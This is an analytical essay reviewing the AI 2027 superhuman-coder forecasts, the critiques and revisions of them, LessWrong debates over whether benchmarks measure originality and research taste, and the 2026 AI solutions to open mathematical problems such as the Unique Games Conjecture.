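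| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | No tests provided, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
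| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide because the ranges have long upper tails, which make the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians. But the simulation also shortens the calendar time as AI begins to help with research. Lifland assumed that AI would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived.

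The estimate for the first gap is based on METR's trend, and the estimate for the cost gap is based on data about falling prices. The forecasters said they had estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. In principle, someone could test each estimate, but no existing benchmark could show when an AI had crossed a gap, because all the relevant benchmarks would be saturated by then.

### The gap for working without feedback

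The forecast uses the feedback gap to quantify the difference between verifiable tasks and judgment tasks. Lifland's intuition was that the gap should be small, because a month-long project contains many stretches without good feedback, and an AI that can finish one has already practised working that way. But he also noted that progress on easy-to-evaluate tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effects on real work had been smaller than he expected. AI might keep improving at checkable tasks largely by trying many things and seeing what works, a method that doesn't help on tasks without good feedback.

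He then built his estimate from three guesses. The first was that taking away best-of-K and other intermediate feedback would set a model back by 1 to 18 months. The second was that this setback covers only 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are really hard to evaluate, so the full distance is 2 to 20 times as long. (Lifland wrote "2 to 10", but only 20 reproduces his result.) The third was that the earlier milestones would already have covered most of the distance, leaving 10% to 50%. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 4.2 months, 6.3 and 0.22, which multiply to 6 months. Lifland had the chatbot o3-mini combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months, and he judged that roughly right.

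Jurkovic also started from best-of-K, which he thought was worth four to eight months of progress and perhaps a third of the gap. That puts the whole gap at 12 to 24 months. He expected the earlier milestones to cover about half of it, leaving about six to 12 months. He then compared METR's messier tasks with its tidier ones. The best result on the messy tasks was seven months behind for tasks over an hour and 15 months behind for shorter ones. All of these figures are longer than his final estimate of three months. He went lower partly because reinforcement learning on easy-to-evaluate tasks might carry over to other tasks, but whether it does is the question the forecast needed to answer.

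FutureSearch's forecasters were more pessimistic and put the gap at 18 months, the longest on their list. They noted that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and checking again. A real project may also have dozens of stakeholders whose wishes are unclear and keep changing.

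None of these numbers measures how well skills transfer from one kind of task to the other. The estimate also greatly affects the forecast, because at the top of Lifland's range, 45 months, this gap would be longer than all his other gaps combined.

### What the forecasters predicted

| Forecaster | Median, horizon method | Median, gaps method | Overall median | Most likely year in the simulations |
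|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 | December 2028 | 2030 | 2026 (horizon), 2027 (gaps) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | October 2027 | 2028 | around 2027 |
| FutureSearch | none | January 2032 | 2033 | 2027 among the most likely |

The overall medians reflect factors outside the simulations, such as geopolitics and the economy. The last column gives the mode, the year in which a superhuman coder most often arrived in the simulations. The mode is earlier than the median because a superhuman coder could hardly arrive more than two years before 2027 but could arrive decades after. Lifland's overall range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

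So 2027 was roughly the forecasters' mode but earlier than their overall medians, which means they did not think a superhuman coder would probably exist by then. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published.

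### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of both methods and the code behind them. The AI Futures Project replied first in a comment and later at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

Much of the critique concerned the faster-than-exponential curve. It reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, so an AI that could only do tasks of a few nanoseconds would reach it as soon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forecasters had still given this curve a probability of 40% or more, and had treated the 10% reduction as certain. titotal also doubted that longer tasks get easier in the way the curve requires, because AI learns from examples, and there are many more examples and tutorials for a week's job than for a year's.

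The AI Futures Project admitted that its reasoning had been underdeveloped and withdrew one supporting argument, about companies releasing their models sooner after training. But it concluded that faster-than-exponential growth should have a probability above 45%, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon on METR's human-based scale, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Lifland answered the objection about nanosecond horizons by saying that the probability of faster-than-exponential growth should be lower when the starting horizon is very short.

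I think the infinity argument is not enough to support the forecast. If AI ever surpasses people at every length of task, the curve must bend upwards somewhere, but that could happen well after the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The argument also gives no reason to choose 10% over 3%. Later data hasn't settled the matter either. Over the 21 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to November 2026, steady growth at 4.5 months per doubling gives 4.7 doublings, and the faster curve gives 6.0. The horizons reported for that period imply about 5.3, roughly midway between the two. The curves separate quickly after that, and by early 2028 they would be seven doublings apart.

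titotal also ran the simulation backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI tools were making AI research slower than it would have been without them, which makes no sense. The cause was a bug. The forecasters had meant to make the extra speed from AI grow exponentially, but their code did this to the total speed. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the intended formula gives 1.87 and the code gave 3.06. Fixing it moved the median back by about nine months. It also made the faster curve fit METR's past data much better and the exponential one worse, though the project put the better fit down to luck, since it had not tried running the model backwards before publication.

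In the benchmark part of the second method, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand instead of the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The hand-entered dates were considerably more spread out. The fit also assumed that AI scores would level off near 2.0, but early scores on an S-shaped curve are very weak evidence of where it will level off. If the ceiling had been 1.4, the benchmark would never have saturated by the forecasters' definition. The project accepted that it had joined the parts of this method badly.

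Both sides agreed that many different curves fit METR's data and lead to very different dates. titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The AI 2027 team replied that people can't avoid making assumptions about AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how soon AI will change the profession, even if they never put a number on it. The team argued that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. They may well be right that the model is worth consulting, but that doesn't justify trusting the particular year it gives.

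Lifland's median for the horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after corrections to the faults that titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, had found, and to a few smaller ones. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project called this a substantial change but a normal one in a young field, and said that 30% is still a serious possibility.

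### The gaps nobody listed

The critic who complained that new gaps appear once AI closes the old ones concluded that adding up gaps is an unreliable way to forecast. One of the forecasters partly agreed, recalling that people once thought AI would need general intelligence to master chess. But he said earlier benchmarks were different because it was generally clearer at the time that solving them would be nowhere near enough for superhuman coding.

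The list includes an entry for gaps it omits, but the size of that entry is another guess. Lifland allows 5.5 months, about an eighth of his total, and FutureSearch allows 14.7 months, about a fifth of its total. If forecasters usually miss half of the gaps, these allowances are much too small. Lifland's overall median was also more than a year later than his median from the gaps method, which leaves some further room for missed gaps.

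The objection shows in which direction the forecast is likely to be wrong, but not by how much. Some of the listed gaps may also close mostly on their own. The forecasters expected this of the gap in handling parallel projects, because an AI that could do month-long work in huge codebases would already have most of the skills needed.

### Later, then earlier again

Lifland made the first revisions in May 2025, after suggestions from Johnson. They delayed his median by 18 months for the horizon method, to February 2029, and by 15 for the gaps method, to March 2030. The most important change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, which accounted for 13 and 8 months respectively. He also let the probability of faster-than-exponential growth rise with the horizon instead of fixing it at the start. The most likely year hardly moved. It became 2027 for the horizon method, and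 2027 and 2028 were about equal for the other. (Fixing the interpolation bug later added the nine months that took the first median to November 2029.)

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which predicts when the automated coder will arrive, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The model starts with METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an automated coder would need. It then adjusts the trend for possible slowdowns in the growth of computing power and hiring, for AI's contribution to research, and for doublings of the time horizon that get easier. A second stage, from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, adds research taste.

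The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old model's. The project attributed this change mostly to better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less to new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. Lifland's parameters gave late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to 2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

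Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised task set showed faster growth, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

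Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The change is a judgment about how benchmark results relate to real work, and it is reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon had led him to expect. But if the long tasks that impressed him had also raised its measured horizon, he counted some of the evidence twice.

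By summer the project itself thought that relying on time horizons had huge weaknesses. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The update added two other ways to estimate the date, using the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

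The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months, until spring 2028. If AI currently makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation gives 33 months.

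If uplift is measured accurately, this method accounts for AI's weakness at judgment tasks. An engineer who spends half the day on decisions that AI can't help with will not become 20 times as fast, however well AI does on benchmarks. But uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's growth rate draws on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, and the project team thinks the employees probably overestimate it.

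All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the forecasters chose the parameters themselves, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Their medians got only slightly earlier that summer, and they clarified that these assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed as much as before. In a note on their differences, the AI Futures Project attributes their largest remaining disagreement about the automated coder to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to one in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that progress is slower.

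### How the near-term predictions turned out

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Other forecasters were also too optimistic, even though extrapolation should work best on verifiable coding tasks like these. Respondents to a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%.

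Forecasters underestimated AI revenue in 2025, although they overestimated performance on a coding benchmark. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Survey respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

Whether time horizons have kept up with the forecast depends on which prediction they are compared with. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the AI Futures Project had shown the public, which contained an error. Across all its quantitative measures, the project estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By the summer of 2026 it had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly because it had dropped some old predictions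 from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores.

In the same typical simulation, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November update reportedly found a 50% horizon of about one working week. If the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon, it was about 8 hours in November and would be about 10 hours by the end of the year, a twelfth of the prediction. On these figures, the trend is about 13 months behind a path to superhuman coding in March 2027, although the November tasks are harder to compare with the old ones and the ratio between the two horizons may have changed.

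## The argument over whether benchmarks capture original thinking

METR's trend could continue exactly as expected and still mislead forecasters if superhuman coding requires a kind of thinking that benchmarks don't measure. People have argued about this since early 2025, mostly on the forum LessWrong. The arguments are informal, but several people wrote down predictions, and the dates for some of these have now passed.

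### Randaly's objection and Lifland's reply

In a longer list of objections in *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong user called Randaly briefly complained that the forecast left out new ideas. The forecaster Lifland replied in one sentence, but gave no evidence that superhuman coding can do without new ideas or that AI already has some. Randaly didn't pursue the point, and the two went on to argue about whether OpenAI could keep raising money.

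Elsewhere in the post, Randaly gives fuller reasons, which start from "legibility", James C. Scott's word for what happens when outsiders simplify and standardise something to measure it. A benchmark makes work legible in this sense. Randaly thought that some kinds of work, such as intuitive leaps and judgments that depend on context, are lost in the process, and that models trained on text would have trouble with them.

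Randaly also argued that a task's length is a poor guide to this kind of difficulty. A leap of mathematical intuition takes a person only a few seconds, but in April 2025 language models arguably couldn't make one. GPT-2, by contrast, could handle 1,024 tokens of text, which Randaly thought would take a person about 15 minutes to read, though three or four minutes is closer to a normal reading speed. If METR had included many tasks that need a quick leap, it might have measured slower growth. But that affects a forecast of superhuman coding only if engineers often have to make such leaps, and Lifland doubted that they do. Randaly still considered METR's trend the best available basis for a precise forecast.

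### Benson-Tilsen and Demski on where ideas come from

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argued about originality at much greater length while debating whether AI would surpass people at almost everything by 2030. Demski initially put the probability at 50% to 60%, while Benson-Tilsen gave the approach of OpenAI and similar companies less than a 4% chance. Surpassing people at almost everything is a much harder milestone than superhuman coding, so the coding forecast could come true even if Benson-Tilsen is right.

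Benson-Tilsen questioned the usual inference that because AI succeeds at more and more tasks, it will soon succeed at truly novel ones. He called an idea "originary" if it arises in a person's own thinking, and non-originary if they copy it. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word, whereas a language model, he said, mostly takes the concept from human text. An originary idea doesn't have to be new to the world, so someone who reinvents a known theorem without help has had one.

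He thought recent progress came mainly from absorbing what people had written, and that this source was nearly exhausted. He compared this to a reservoir that fills quickly because somebody has opened a dam upstream. Once the dam is fully open, the speed at which the water has been rising is a bad guide to what comes next. Human writing also leaves out most of the process of discovery. Mathematicians publish the proof but not the hundreds of small ideas they tried and dropped, so a model trained on their papers learns little about how they found it. Finally, he thought that when a model does something that seemed to need general intelligence, people rightly think better of the model but fail to conclude that the task needed less intelligence than it seemed to.

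Demski replied that models no longer learn only from human writing. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write down. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on verifiable tasks raises it to whatever developers can test, which may be far beyond what people can do. He also thought that a model could achieve a lot without much creativity. A model that could draw every conclusion that follows from combining things people already know, which he called the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, would answer questions better than any human expert.

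Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how to interpret the evidence that models form ideas. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski took this as a small sign of creativity, but Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a name to something it already had. Demski worried about a "god of the gaps", where people keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

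Demski's own experience was closer to Benson-Tilsen's view. He could discuss category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, with a model at length and get accurate answers as long as he kept to textbook material. When he asked a model to apply the ideas in a slightly new way, it made basic mistakes, though he hadn't tried this with reasoning models. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove. By the end of the dialogue he had lowered his probability to about 30%.

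Benson-Tilsen was right that a growing list of completed tasks doesn't by itself show that models will complete novel ones. But if recent gains had come mostly from human text, and developers had nearly used it up, progress should have slowed. Instead, METR's time horizons kept doubling about every four months until at least November 2026. That fits Demski's account of ceilings better, though only for tasks that developers can check.

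Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to make concrete predictions, because he thought people demand them as a way to avoid understanding an idea. He still predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science by themselves, or match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less, since he had in mind about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by the age of 40.

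### Ruthenis's bear case, and how it changed

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) makes a related argument with more predictions about engineering. Ruthenis pictures a language model's abilities as a set of separate points, one for each problem whose solution is in the training data, plus a small area around each point. This would explain why a model can do one task but fail at another that would be easy for anyone who could do the first. In this picture, more training data adds points and raises benchmark scores, but the model doesn't get much better at problems far from any point.

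In March 2025 he predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over much beyond domains with easy verification. He thought that by the 2030s language models would be very useful tools, but no autonomous AI engineer would match ten human ones. He also expected GPT-5 to be a smaller improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4. That prediction is hard to score because by "GPT-5" he meant a much larger model of the same type, and he already suspected that OpenAI would give the name to something else.

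In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis doubted that longer chains of reasoning would lead to AI "solving" mathematics, but said that if they did, his other predictions might fail too. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, from October 2025, drops this caveat. It appears to be by Ruthenis as well, since its author mentions having earlier described language models as "sleepwalking", which is Ruthenis's comparison. By then he thought that language models could basically automate formal mathematics without having new ideas. People often have to invent a concept to get through a proof, because they can keep only about seven things in mind at once and can learn only so much in a lifetime. A model can hold far more in its context and may recall an obscure theorem that completes the proof.

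So a result that might have overturned the argument in March was compatible with it in October. Ruthenis made this change before AI solved several famous open problems in 2026, so he didn't make it to explain them away. But it makes his view harder to refute, especially as he admits in *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* that he can't define innovation precisely. He gave about an 80% chance that language models would either never automate their own development or do so with disappointing results. Even in those cases, he expected them to automate large parts of software engineering without becoming superhuman coders, because they would still need people to reliably finish anything.

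Ruthenis had already struggled to say what would change his mind. In January 2025, in the comments on *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, Kokotajlo asked him to name a feat that would, and he first suggested inventing a new field of science. Other commenters objected that this would come too late to be useful. Ruthenis then proposed watching whether an AI could solve harder and harder research problems by thinking for longer, without much more human supervision. One long line of thought would have to help much more than many short ones run in parallel. He excluded mathematics benchmarks unless the model's written reasoning showed that it was approaching the problem strategically, because a model could otherwise pass them by generating proofs and checking each one until something worked.

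### A crux that the data settled

In the comments on AI 2027, a sceptic expected no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, and one of the scenario's authors asked for a disagreement they could resolve sooner. They chose METR's time-horizon trend. The sceptic thought that horizons would level off instead of growing fourfold within a year, and was more confident that they wouldn't grow 16-fold in two. The author agreed that superhuman coding was probably further away than he thought if the trend faltered, and the sceptic agreed to become very worried if it continued.

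The trend continued, with the best published horizon rising from about an hour to about five hours by November 2025. A year later, METR reportedly measured a horizon of a working week, 40 times the original figure, although it had changed its tasks in the meantime. In December 2025 the sceptic described increasingly trusting straight lines like METR's, at least in the short to medium term, because they had held up so far.

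A second sceptic in the same discussion said this wasn't the right crux. They could easily imagine a model beating METR's eight-hour tasks within 21 months, by around January 2027. But they expected that such a model, given the information on a software engineer's workstation, still couldn't reliably do a day of the engineer's work. Its performance on real work would improve but fall further behind its benchmark performance. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the eight-hour tasks about a year before that date. The claim about real work is the part that matters for superhuman coding, and further growth on METR's chart can't confirm or refute it.

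Personal experience doesn't settle the argument either. A programmer writing on the LessWrong page for *AI 149* described repeatedly taking time away from heavy coding, becoming convinced by other people's reports that AI had made a huge leap, and then going back to coding with it and finding that advanced AI seemed further away than ever. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had come to expect automated coding sooner because of Opus 4.6.

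| Who | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First sceptic, spring 2025 | METR's horizons won't grow 16-fold in two years | They grew about 40-fold in 21 months |
| Second sceptic, spring 2025 | Models may pass eight-hour tasks by about January 2027, but won't reliably do an engineer's day of work | The first half came true in early 2026; the second depends on evidence from real work |
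| *A Bear Case*, March 2025 | Longer reasoning probably won't solve mathematics | AI has solved several famous open problems |
| *A Bear Case*, March 2025 | No autonomous engineers worth ten human ones by the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Benson-Tilsen, July 2025 | No steady supply of interesting mathematical concepts, and no insightful science, from AI alone for a few years | The period is still running |
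| Demski, July 2025 | By mid-2027, AI coding and mathematics from plain instructions will mostly "just work" for experienced people | Not yet due |

The sceptics have done worst on predictions about verifiable tasks. Most of their other predictions are not yet due or are hard to score, so their poor record on verifiable tasks is only weak evidence about the rest.

### Do benchmarks contain only solved problems?

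A commenter on *A Bear Case* challenged sceptics to build a benchmark that models couldn't saturate until somebody made a crucial breakthrough. People keep trying, the commenter said, and models keep saturating their benchmarks. Another replied that this is to be expected, because researchers use benchmarks that are easy to verify, which models can quickly learn to beat, while those that are hard to verify don't catch on. The same person suggested harder tests, such as playing unfamiliar games against ordinary people, finding and completing paid jobs on freelancing sites, or enrolling at a remote university and graduating. Someone working on a paper at METR agreed that this was a big limitation and wanted to measure the first two. The third would be much harder, since a degree takes people years.

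Benchmark designers clearly favour problems whose answers they know. This would make a forecast of superhuman coding too early only if models are improving more slowly on the problems designers leave out and software engineers need to solve such problems. A list of excluded problems doesn't establish either condition.

The selection is also less complete than it looks, because by Benson-Tilsen's definition an idea can be originary without being new to the world. A benchmark designer can therefore keep a known answer private and test whether a model finds it independently, though nobody outside the company that trained the model can easily check that the training data contains nothing similar.

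Neither private answers nor Epoch AI's open problems can test for something like a new concept that makes a whole field easier to think about. Benson-Tilsen thought benchmarks would almost necessarily miss such ideas, because a benchmark is hard to build without short tasks, clear feedback and many similar examples. Demski answered that his failed conversations about category theory were a test, and that someone could turn them into a benchmark. He was probably right about that case, because mathematicians can mark the answers. It's less clear how anyone would mark an unfamiliar way of organising a codebase before a team had worked with it for a while.

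A commenter on *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* made the more practical suggestion of looking for "anti-saturated" benchmarks, where scores have barely moved from zero. If sceptics are right that some abilities haven't improved at all, they should be able to build such tests, and the scores should stay low as models get larger.

### Could originality be a long series of ordinary steps?

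Kokotajlo suggested in the same discussion that AI might lack new ideas simply because finding one usually takes a lot of work, and the models of early 2025 couldn't work alone for long. They were bad at planning, noticing when they were stuck and learning as they went. If that was the main obstacle, models with longer time horizons would also do original work, and METR's trend would capture much more than routine coding.

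He also explained why nobody would have expected this. Suppose GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at innovation, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. AI would have improved steadily without producing anything people would call an innovation. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that AI was improving, but the example shows that a lack of visible innovations is weak evidence that it wasn't.

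The progress of AI research offers some support for this. A commenter on *A Bear Case* pointed to a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time by a factor of 15 through 21 separate innovations, or about 14% each. Ruthenis objected that major inventions often don't come from improving existing ones, just as nobody got to the aeroplane by improving carriages. Others replied that even the transformer, the design behind most current language models, combined several earlier ideas. Attention, one of its main parts, had already been used in machine translation for three years.

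Small steps are much easier to combine when you can tell which ones worked. Suppose an invention takes ten steps, and each attempt at a step has a 20% chance of being right. If you can check every step, you need five attempts per step on average, or 50 in all. If you can check only the finished result, each try has about a one in ten million chance of getting all ten steps right. The contestants could check every step, because they could time the training after each change. An engineer with a good set of tests can often do something similar, but one choosing an architecture that must last five years is closer to being able to check only the finished result.

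The argument therefore holds only if original work consists of steps that each give some sign of progress. Benson-Tilsen thought the ideas needed for general intelligence don't come through such steps. On this view, most people never have one, and those who do have struggled for a long time with a subject they know deeply. Demski thought this varies by field. In his experience, you can sit down with a typical algorithm and find a few improvements that make it 10 or 100 times faster. His example is more relevant to predicting a superhuman coder, whose job includes speeding up algorithms but not founding new sciences.

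### Can fast engineering replace research taste?

The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require the ability to choose experiments, so weak research taste alone wouldn't stop AI from reaching that milestone. But research taste affects how much a superhuman coder would speed up AI research, and it matters for the design decisions that are part of coding.

The main debate is again in the comments on *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*. One commenter thought there was about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would do most of a research engineer's job at an AI company and make the company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. Ruthenis thought this help might double their productivity but wouldn't multiply it by ten. He argued that researchers are limited by computing power and by the taste to pick the right idea before spending millions of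 dollars on a large training run. If the shortage were of competent engineers, he said, rich AI companies would already have hired them.

The commenter answered that engineering is most of the labour in AI research, that plenty of people have reasonable taste, and that companies seem to want fast engineers about as much as research scientists. Companies also can't hire people who work ten times as fast, around the clock, for almost nothing, so it proves little that they haven't. In the comments on *AI 2027*, someone else argued nearly the opposite, that very good engineers can already implement any well-specified idea within hours, so the slow part of research is finding a good idea and the exact version that works.

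Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, a job that took 100 hours now takes 55, with 5 hours of coding and 50 of waiting. One participant calculated that they would get about 80% more done. Even instant coding would only double their output. To become ten times as productive, they would have to cut waiting and anything else AI can't speed up to below 10% of their original time. People would rearrange their work to wait less, so the real gain would be somewhat larger, but Ruthenis's guess of a doubling is not unreasonable.

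Another question is whether AIs can make up for worse ideas by running more experiments. If one in five of an expert's ideas works and only one in 50 of an AI's does, the AI needs ten times as many experiments to get as many successes. Cheap programming makes each experiment easier to write, but the chips to run it still cost money. The commenter estimated that running 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each active a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year. Another participant calculated that spending another $400,000 on experiments would give each copy $8,000 a year, roughly enough to rent one high-end AI chip while it waited for results. The choice would then be between many unreliable researchers with one chip each and a few excellent ones with tens of thousands. The first commenter expected companies to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on the AI engineers,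 and pointed out that engineers can also make experiments cheaper.

Fast engineering can replace more taste in ordinary software, where comparing the speed of several designs takes little computing power. It can replace much less when a company has to train a large model to find out who was right.

Demski proposed leaving taste to people. A professor may have a vision that takes several generations of students 30 years to implement. If AI could implement it in a few weeks, researchers could test a huge number of ideas that nobody has had time to try, and would learn faster which ones were good. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would help, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research he thought mattered.

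### How much original-looking code is recombination?

Some programs look inventive to non-programmers but consist almost entirely of familiar parts. A commenter on *AI 2027* argued that this explains why models were already good at building the visible part of websites. Web developers solve the same problems over and over, so someone who knows the standard solutions can describe most new projects very briefly. If most of an engineer's work is like this, AI could do it without much originality.

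Ruthenis accepted that recombination could go far, but thought it an inefficient way to solve unusual problems. He compared it to filling in a shape with paper cut-outs instead of colouring it with a pencil. With enough cut-outs you can get as close to the outline as you like, but a complicated outline needs an enormous number of them. In the same exchange, on *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, Kokotajlo doubted that recombination was so different from building a solution from scratch. He asked why a model wouldn't learn to build solutions from scratch, since training on hard mathematics should reward it for doing so.

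Even familiar parts have to work together. Ruthenis gave an example from AI training. One trick might need the model's internal data in a certain format, while another is fast because it always keeps the data in a different format. An engineer then has to give up one of the tricks or find a clever way to reconcile them. A large system involves thousands of such conflicts, and resolving them takes detailed knowledge of the whole system and good judgment about what to sacrifice.

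Much of that knowledge is private. Another commenter on *AI 2027* pointed out that most software work depends heavily on a company's existing code, infrastructure and business. A model can't have learned these from public text, but a company can let an agent read its code. The agent's success then depends mostly on how well it handles a large amount of information at once. Difficulty with this is a different weakness from a lack of new ideas, and developers are working hard to fix it.

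Recombination also works better when something can reject the bad combinations. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* applies this to AI research, where a company can measure whether a change improved a model. An agent that gets stuck doesn't need the insight to free itself, because a program can detect that the attempt isn't producing anything and start another. Ruthenis gave only about a 5% chance that language models would automate their own development this way with impressive results, but his explanation of how it might happen applies equally well to coding with good tests.

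Without such a check, someone has to recognise which combination is good. Ruthenis suspected that people often do this for the model without noticing. In *A Bear Case* he argued that models seem clever in brainstorming because the user picks out the promising suggestions, and that a model left alone picks the good ones no more often than chance. An engineer who asks for five designs and builds the best one may credit the model with the engineer's own judgment.

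## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

In 2026 AI models solved dozens of open mathematical problems, including several that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Humans were heavily involved in some of the solutions. Sceptics had argued that even perfect benchmark scores would be weak evidence of original reasoning, because benchmarks mostly contain problems whose answers somebody already knows. That objection doesn't apply to open problems, and these solutions are the strongest evidence so far that models can solve original problems when a machine can check the answer.

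The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42% of them, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of an argument.

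### The Unique Games Conjecture

One example of a unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, each a whole number from 0 to 9. Every clue links two unknowns. For example, the second number might be three more than the first, counting round from 9 back to 0. Researchers call these games "unique" because if you know either number in a clue, there is exactly one possibility for the other.

If all the clues can hold at once, the puzzle is easy. You guess one number, follow the clues to all the others, and start again with a different guess if you reach a contradiction. You need at most ten guesses. But if 1% of the clues are wrong and you don't know which, this method soon fails, because every wrong clue you follow makes the numbers you work out from it wrong too.

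The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that if the unknowns can take enough different values, it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the clues can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can. He conjectured the same for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that researchers believe have none.

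The conjecture matters because it implies that many practical problems are hard to approximate beyond a certain point. One example is dividing the computers in a network into two groups so that as many cables as possible run between the groups. Semidefinite programming always finds a division with at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the same holds for a series of optimisation problems.

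OpenAI's model proved the conjecture, and a Lean version of the proof accompanies the paper. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. He published the messages she sent him on the night of the release.

Moshkovitz singled out the proof's code as new. Proofs in this field often replace each possible value with a long string of bits, chosen so that a test can read just a few bits and still detect most strings that don't encode a value. The best-known example, the long code, needs 2ᵏ bits for k possible values, or 1,024 bits for ten values and over a million for twenty. Researchers later found a much shorter one, the short code. Moshkovitz wrote that the model's proof uses neither, and instead "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively. A noise test compares bits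 whose positions differ by small random changes. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

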